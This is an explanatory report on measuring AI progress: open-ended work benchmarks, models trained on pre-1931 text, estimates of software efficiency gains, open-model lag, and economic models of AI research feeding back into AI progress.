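AI does less well on most paid work, which has no single correct answer, than on mathematics and diagnosis, where someone can check the answer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures how often people judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%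 for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The index does not isolate reasoning well. An agent can fail an animation project because it can't see that a movement looks wrong or because it delivers a damaged file, and good reasoning would not necessarily prevent either failure.

Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own work comes closer to isolating the problem, because much of that work is research and writing. Hong reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of Epoch's standard for its staff, and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, a fairly well-defined job. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

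That last weakness could slow further progress, because one obvious way to score open-ended work for reinforcement learning is to use another model. If models give higher scores to the kind of work they already produce, training on those scores would reinforce the faults that Epoch's staff noticed.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is certainly a gap, since one model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while others of the same generation can't reliably identify the main point of a research project. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because no common scale covers both kinds of task. AI is also improving at open-ended work, with success on the Remote Labor Index rising more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of that improvement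 may come from skills learned on verifiable tasks, but developers also pay experts for examples of office work, and the index doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Training a model on the past

A harder test of reasoning would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested stopping the training data in 1911 and seeing whether the model could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several people have since tried small versions of this test, and none of their models has rediscovered a major theory.

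*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张佳欣, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on these attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then described experiments to the model, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it never developed the idea. Most of its answers imitated the language of old physics books without making sense of the physics. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a man in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, which should have made the task much easier.

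*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers propose testing it on later inventions such as the helicopter, and have already tried it on computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed the model a few short programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new one. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Its best solution decoded a simple cipher, which required only changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus. This suggests that the model had inferred that decoding reverses encoding.

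Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text is difficult. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws, because some of its training text was misdated. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Predictions get worse after the cut-off date, as they should, but a few leaked pages on the right subject could still spoil a test of discovery.

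Size is a bigger problem. SK Telecom trained its model on nearly 40 times as much data as talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. But that ChatGPT made no scientific discoveries, even though it was trained on the modern web. So we can infer little from these failures about what a leading model could do with the evidence Einstein had.

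Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks a larger model would fail too. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction finds general patterns in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. He argues that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce it because it was a new set of premises.

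An experiment by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict orbits, but the researchers found that it used a different, wrong law for each system. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, however, because this model was trained only on orbits and not on any writing about physics.

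Recent mathematics provides a version of Hassabis's test in which the answers can't have leaked into the training data, because nobody knew them when the models were trained. AI has passed this test repeatedly. In May 2026 it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. Claude's chain of theta lifts is at least as inventive. Zahavy could reply that the axioms were fixed and that people had already asked the questions. Einstein, by contrast, had to decide for himself that the equal rate at which heavy and light objects fall needed an explanation.

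## What puts one AI system ahead of another: compute, algorithms or data

A company's new AI model usually outperforms its model from the year before, and rival companies' models differ in capability even when they come out in the same month. The better model may have had more training compute, better algorithms or better data. Compute is the easiest to track. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The effects of algorithms and data are hard to separate, so researchers usually measure them together as software progress, which means reaching the same capability with less training compute.

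### A curve that shifts to the left

Suppose a developer trains four models with the same method and data, each with ten times as much compute as the last, and gives them all the same test. The developer then improves the method and trains four more. The scores here are invented:

| Training compute (operations) | Score with old method | Score with new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10 | 20 |
| 10²² | 20 | 30 |
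| 10²³ | 30 | 40 |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 50 |

On a graph where each step to the right means ten times as much compute, both sets of scores form straight lines, and the new line lies one step to the left of the old one. The new method reaches 40 points with 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁴, an efficiency gain of 10. The developer can keep the score at 40 and save 90% of the compute, or spend the full 10²⁴ operations and score 50. The old method would have needed 10²⁵ operations for that. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute:

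effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

If the developer took a year to find the new method, software progress was tenfold that year.

### Estimates from 3 to 20 times a year

Companies rarely train old and new methods side by side and publish the results, so researchers have to estimate the difference from existing models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It adjusts the Chinchilla formula for prediction error so that each parameter and each token counts for more each year. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a roughly threefold gain per year. Between 2014 and 2023, this compounded to a gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold.

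Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on 38 benchmarks. To find out how much compute alone contributes, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training method and data. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units whenever compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, capability rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what extra compute could explain. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore

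exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A third method fixes a level of capability and tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across capability levels, and by a weighted average factor of nearly 60. Scher's overall guess for the following year was a factor of 20.

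*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) focuses more on the cost of running models than on the cost of training them, and combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 papers, gave a new best guess of about 10 times a year, though he suggested that his answer might vary from day to day.

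| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Catching up with earlier models (Scher's overall guess) | 20 | 2–200 |
| Mainly the cost of running models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| All training, including reinforcement learning (Ho's 2026 guess) | 10 | 2–50 |

### Why the estimates disagree

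The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, and it ends just before developers began to train models to reason at length. Scher measured catch-up, which can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs.

The estimates also depend heavily on how much of the improvement is attributed to compute. In the 2025 paper, the estimated software gain is 4 times a year using only the Llama 2 family and 20 times a year using only the Llama 3.1 family. Extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the general improvement is attributed to software. The paper doesn't establish why that family behaved differently.

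Data on training compute is also scarce, because companies often keep it secret. Scher's results for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper, objected that a few inefficient models had distorted the results. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was trained with a lot of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so later models could easily match it with far less. Scher repeated the analysis without the models Shah named, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

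*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a deeper problem with the 2024 estimate, whose formula assumes that every lab's software is equally good in any given year. A lab with better algorithms might use less data because it can outperform its competitors without more. Fitting the formula would then underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data in the Chinchilla formula at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Correcting for this would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the bias would run the other way if labs with better algorithms used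 more data.

A direct comparison suggests progress has been faster than that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho's essay puts the implied gain at 2- to 5-fold per year. A several-fold gain per year is a reasonable summary of the evidence, which doesn't support any single number.

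### Better data

Many researchers call all of this "algorithmic progress", which suggests a steady stream of inventions. Ho doubts that inventions can account for so much. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make the newer model's software about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look that different.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the improvement credited to algorithms came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle, and Qwen3 to a child whose parents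 have drilled it for the exam since birth. Llama 2 may well know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

Millidge proposed testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data. The experiment on Patel's website was a small version of this test, and showed a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from designs over six years. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the newest design and data together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give a much larger improvement of about 44 times.

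This result supports Millidge's view of the relative importance of data, but 1.57 times a year is far below Ho's figure of 10. The experiment left out synthetic text, expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning, which probably contributed much of the recent progress. It also did not count the benefit of designs that make larger training runs possible, as many do by keeping training stable or memory use manageable as models grow.

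Distillation can produce much larger savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT and needed only 3% as much training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, and researchers normally count only the smaller model's compute, so the saving looks like software progress. The same thing happens when a large model writes synthetic text to train a smaller one. Ho thinks data accounts for a large share of the measured gains but doubts that it accounts for all of them, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

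### Innovations that pay off at scale

The other explanation is that a few old inventions became more valuable as developers used more compute. In the hypothetical example, the new method was ten times as efficient at every scale. Suppose instead that the two methods score the same at 10²¹ operations, but each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points to the new method's score and 10 to the old method's. At 10²² operations the new method scores 25, and the old method would need 3.2 times as much compute to match it. That multiple rises to 10 at 10²³ operations and 32 at 10²⁴. A company that used ten times as much compute each year would measure a 3.2-fold gain in software efficiency each year, even if nobody had invented anything since the first year.

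Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training small models with older and newer components. Most of the improvements they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the reduction barely changed with scale. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It processes each word by referring directly to all the earlier ones, whereas the older LSTM design reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary.

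In the first version of the study, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised figures are 7.9 and 29. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 |
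| Using more text relative to the number of parameters (the Chinchilla result) | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total (product, before rounding) | 3,360 |

The values in the first two rows both grow with scale, and together they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Better data, which the experiments did not test, may explain part of that gap.

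If this is right, the rate of progress depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. By the same extrapolation, the efficiency of the latest Transformers grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they remain only twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the baseline could therefore keep measuring rapid progress even if developers found nothing new.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations and the 2023 figure lies five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Small changes matter over that distance. The first version of the study extended the curves to 10²³ operations and found a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. LSTMs might also look better if researchers had spent years learning to scale them, as they did with Transformers.

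*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the study as conclusive evidence against the usual model, in which software multiplies compute equally at every scale. It offers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is greater than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows, which would make it hard for AI research to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are too small for the results to be called "conclusive". Ho also points out that AI improved a great deal in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

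### How much of a lab's lead comes from compute

A lab can be ahead of its rivals because of its compute, algorithms or data. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these factors with data on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The release date captures software progress shared across the field. The developer captures anything that makes one company's models consistently better than others trained at the same time with the same compute.

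For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The top score rose from 30% for Llama 2 to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose estimated training compute was about 5,000 times greater. Shared software progress over the same period contributed only a factor of 7.5. Some compute figures for private models are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 could be far too high. But compute was still the largest contributor when the researchers left those estimates out.

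Companies differed much more in how well they made small models. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which are trained largely on synthetic text, so its advantage may well come from data. Mertens and colleagues can't tell, because their measure of a company's advantage includes its datasets and any larger models used to train its own.

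Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A company with a reliable secret method would presumably use it every time. The study excludes reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about which companies have been best at reinforcement learning since.

### The argument from catch-up

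Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that data is what puts labs ahead, citing how quickly followers catch up. Anyone can pay to use a rival's model, collect its answers and train on them. This transfers much of what the model learned from its data, but not the training settings or small design changes used to build it. If those hidden methods drove progress, Patel reasons, followers would find it harder to catch up.

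DeepSeek seems to fit this account, since it came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute. Ho thinks this is less surprising if software improves several times a year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. But methods can spread too. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and competitors can learn from a successful product which approach is worth trying. OpenAI never published how it trained o1, but it announced that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked. Fast catch-up is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of data than Patel suggests.

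Compute alone could also produce a lag of a few months. If physical compute grows 5-fold a year and software efficiency 10-fold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. A follower with equally good software but only a quarter of the leader's compute would be about four months behind, since log 4 / log 50 is 0.35 years. With a tenth of the compute, the follower would be seven months behind. If software efficiency grows only 3-fold a year, the two lags become six and ten months. To show that distillation matters, Patel would have to show that followers are closer than their compute can explain, but most labs don't publish how much compute they use.

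Private user data should have the opposite effect from distillation, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can learn from their requests and corrections, and rivals can't buy those records. If this data were decisive, the companies with the most users would pull steadily ahead. In late 2025, however, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. The ten included models from xAI, which had far fewer users than OpenAI or Google.

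xAI may have made up for that with compute. According to Ho's essay, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, with around one-fifth of the training compute. OpenAI's users may have contributed to that efficiency, but so may its algorithms, its purchased data or distillation from its own larger models. Whatever the mixture, a rival could match it by spending five times as much compute.

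A single scale of capability also doesn't show what each lab is good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different goals. A lab can lead in coding because it built more coding tasks to train on, even if its general methods are no better.

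### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the best public measure of catch-up. They are usually compared with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at three months in October 2025 and raised it to four in May 2026. The average gap in scores was then 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tests of particular skills show longer lags. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the two most recent results.

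| Test | Published | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | 4 |
| Cyber skills (AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 |

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten when they were private. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, or distillation may pass on common skills better than rare ones. In either case, followers have caught up less than the general index suggests, and part of the leaders' advantage is harder to copy than Patel's argument implies.

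A follower also can't distil a model without access to it. OpenAI solved its fluid-flow problem with an unreleased model, so no competitor could train on that model's answers. These lags are between open models and publicly available closed models, and the leading labs' best internal models may be further ahead. Distillation helps followers stay close behind a public leader, but a lab that reserved its strongest model for its own research could keep its lead for longer.

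## How AI research done by AI feeds back into AI progress

A lab that keeps its strongest model for its own research can use it to build a better one, which can then do more of the next round of research. If this loop makes progress faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find.

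### The standard model

The usual way to model this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed the following equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how quickly it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each one is. In most work on AI, A stands for software efficiency, or how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of computation.

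The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many, because people try the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional rate of growth:

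growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each time A doubles, the same group of researchers improves it by only half as large a percentage per year. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls towards zero. Jones explains the steady growth of technology by the continuing rise in the number of researchers. In AI, researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data, as Tadepalli points out.

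Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this becomes a model of AI improving AI. Suppose AI systems do all the research. Their labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

Here C is the inference compute that a developer devotes to research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

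growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

C is fixed, so the growth rate depends only on efficiency, A. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1. The reason is fairly intuitive: each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner if it needs less than twice as much research as the last one. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

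### What r does over several doublings

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 30 days and no effort is duplicated, so λ is 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 1.35 times as long when r is 0.7 and 0.85 times as long when r is 1.3.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Days it takes if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
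| 1st | 2× | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 4× | 40 | 30 | 26 |
| 3rd | 8× | 54 | 30 | 22 |
| 4th | 16× | 73 | 30 | 19 |
| 5th | 32× | 98 | 30 | 16 |
| 10th | 1,024× | 435 | 30 | 7 |
| Total for all ten | | 1,605 | 300 | 162 |

A thousandfold gain takes more than four years if r is 0.7 and a little over five months if r is 1.3. If r stayed at 1.3 forever, all the remaining doublings would fit into the next 41 days, and efficiency would be infinite on day 203. Nobody expects that to happen, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

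Duplicated effort makes both paths less extreme. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.3, each doubling takes 92% as long as the one before, instead of 85%. So two forecasters who agree on r can still disagree about how sharply progress accelerates.

Progress can also be fast without accelerating. Even when r is 0.7, efficiency rises 32-fold in under ten months. For the first year, the loop's initial speed matters as much as whether r is above 1.

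### Davidson's forecast of 2023

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy applied equations of this type to both software and hardware, with AI gradually taking over the research. Takeoff here again means the period from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. Davidson guessed that getting from 20% to full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

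In Davidson's model, effective compute is the product of software quality, the computation a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent. In a rough calculation with no help from AI, it grew about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase took eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment gave 12 years. When Davidson let AI automate research and other work as it improved, the time fell to five years, so the feedback from AI cut the length of takeoff by more than half.

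Davidson's median fell further, to about three years, when he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Assuming no sudden jumps, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 15%, and shorter than five years at about 60%. When he measured takeoff from the point at which AI could automate 20% of AI research, his median was five years instead of three, because that point would probably come earlier.

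Many of the very short takeoffs in Davidson's simulations happened because a developer could quickly move a much larger share of the world's chips into a single training run, not only because of software feedback. A lead gained this way depends on hardware and can't keep growing once the developer is using most of the chips. The forecast also predates most of the progress described so far. When Davidson wrote it, he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The forecast's method, which later models simplified, is now more useful than its predictions.

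### Estimating r from history

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether progress would accelerate once AI could do every task in AI research and development, leaving out growth in hardware and spending. They set no end point, so their work gives no takeoff time that can be compared directly with the three years above.

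The value of r when AI does the research is unknown, but we can estimate it from past research by humans. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, efficiency should grow r times as fast. For example, across many kinds of computer algorithm, the typical efficiency gain was 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson warn that this estimate is especially uncertain, because nobody counted the people who worked on those particular algorithms.

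Epoch AI had made more careful estimates for several fields. The table adds a later estimate for language models that Tadepalli lists.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
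| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the true values may not be. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and even that assumes that the number of researchers is a good measure of research effort. The estimates also mostly cover training efficiency, while the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on how efficiently a trained model runs.

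Eth and Davidson then raised the figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, because models also gain new abilities and because better ways of using a finished model multiply the gains from training. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which researchers would not have if hardware stayed fixed. Both adjustments are judgements, and the true value could be above or below 1.

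Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall to zero, because research can't improve software beyond the physical limit of what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit is close to human ability, since being the first species on Earth able to do science doesn't make humans the best possible at it. They also expect AI training to use far more computation than a human brain does while growing up, which leaves room for improvement.

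Forethought calculated that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. Millions of copies might be possible by the time AI could do all the research. Eth and Davidson roughly guessed that software efficiency would then start doubling every month or two, compared with every six months in 2025. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, and the explosion would not begin until efficiency improved.

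### More workers or better thinkers

In this model, doubling efficiency means having twice as many AI researchers, each as good as before. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that modelling a true intelligence explosion remains an important gap. The model covers speed and number of copies as sources of advantage, but has no term for better reasoning.

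*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar conversion. It estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. The estimate combines more chips, more efficient models and smarter models into one quantity, so an improvement in reasoning counts as an increase in the number of workers. Because it includes growth in hardware, the estimate is of little use for predicting what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

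Ord regards the labour model as roughly a lower limit, because AI systems doing research could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive. This seems right, but the model also assumes that AI can already do a researcher's whole job, an ability that would have to come from better reasoning.

Putting intelligence into the equation is hard because it has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess, where players have ratings on a scale called Elo. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of Elo points each year, so their progress is linear on that scale. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Whether progress is accelerating can therefore depend on which reasonable scale a researcher picks.

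A measure can even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, that only means it has stopped making mistakes on that type of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, because a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in METR's tests but might still learn slowly or lack originality. A system trained with unlimited effective compute might have similar gaps, because current training methods could still fail on tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically.

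### The time that one round takes

The equations so far also assume that every improvement helps immediately. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, build it into a model and often train that model before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. Audio feedback has a similar delay. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl grows in steps.

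The steps make a large difference to the mathematics. Take an invented case in which efficiency starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, measured per month. If the feedback is continuous, efficiency becomes infinite after exactly one month. Now suppose that each improvement takes a month to come into use:

A(next month) = A + A²

Efficiency is then 2 after one month, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. It grows very quickly but is finite on every date. No rule of this kind can reach infinity in a limited time if each round takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of rounds can fit into that period.

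Ord proves that growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity by a fixed date, only if the rounds of improvement shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the improvements add up to more than any limit. Rounds of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on would all be over within two years. If the rounds instead took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, shrinking in proportion to 1/n, their total length would grow without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters, since even adding the same small amount each round would be enough if the rounds shrank quickly enough.

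This is where an AI system's speed matters most. Running more copies can increase how much a lab learns in each round, but it doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Suppose a round consists of 60 days of thinking and programming followed by 40 days of training, and that each round doubles efficiency. These figures are invented:

| Speed of thinking and programming | Days per round | Full rounds in a year | Gain in a year |
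|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 | 3 | 8× |
| Ten times faster | 46 | 7 | 128× |
| Infinitely fast | 40 | 9 | 512× |

A tenfold increase in speed raises the yearly gain from 8-fold to 128-fold. Further increases in speed add much less, because training then takes up most of each round.

To go further, the developer has to shorten training itself. Eth and Davidson suggest splitting the gains from better algorithms between shorter training runs and more capable models. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Labs could also rely on changes that need little training, such as better instructions for the model or better software around it.

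Ord is more doubtful that the rounds can keep shrinking. A round takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, months for pre-training, and seconds for the software around a model. The quickest rounds improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of gains if nothing else changes. He thinks it quite plausible that growth will speed up while AI is shortening the rounds, settle at a constant but much higher percentage rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally taper off as the technology approaches a limit.

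Neither Ord nor Eth and Davidson predict infinite efficiency, and both accounts allow a long period of acceleration. They disagree mainly about what comes afterwards. Ord also stresses that a slower kind of growth could still be dangerous: if AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Ord's argument also implies that early growth is limited evidence of what will follow. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Someone using Jones's equation might conclude that it will reach infinity in a finite time, but the growth rate can keep rising this way forever without that happening. An r above 1 over a few years is some evidence of a coming explosion, but only over the range that researchers have measured. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times,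 especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### Many first-year students against one outstanding researcher

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects to a different part of the standard model. Jones's equation adds all researchers together, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The students could run many experiments, but adding more students doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. The same doubt applies to a huge number of copies of a mediocre model.

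Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and tracks AI's capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. Gains in efficiency add more AI researchers, and gains in capability widen the range of work they can do.

The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how far it does. At zero, research is like a recipe in which extra flour is useless without more eggs. Higher values allow more flexibility. With people doing only the tasks that AI can't, total research output is

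R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, L is the number of human researchers, and X is AI labour, counted as the equivalent number of researchers. The exponent on X is negative because σ is below 1. As X becomes very large, the term containing it shrinks to nothing, which leaves a ceiling:

maximum R = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

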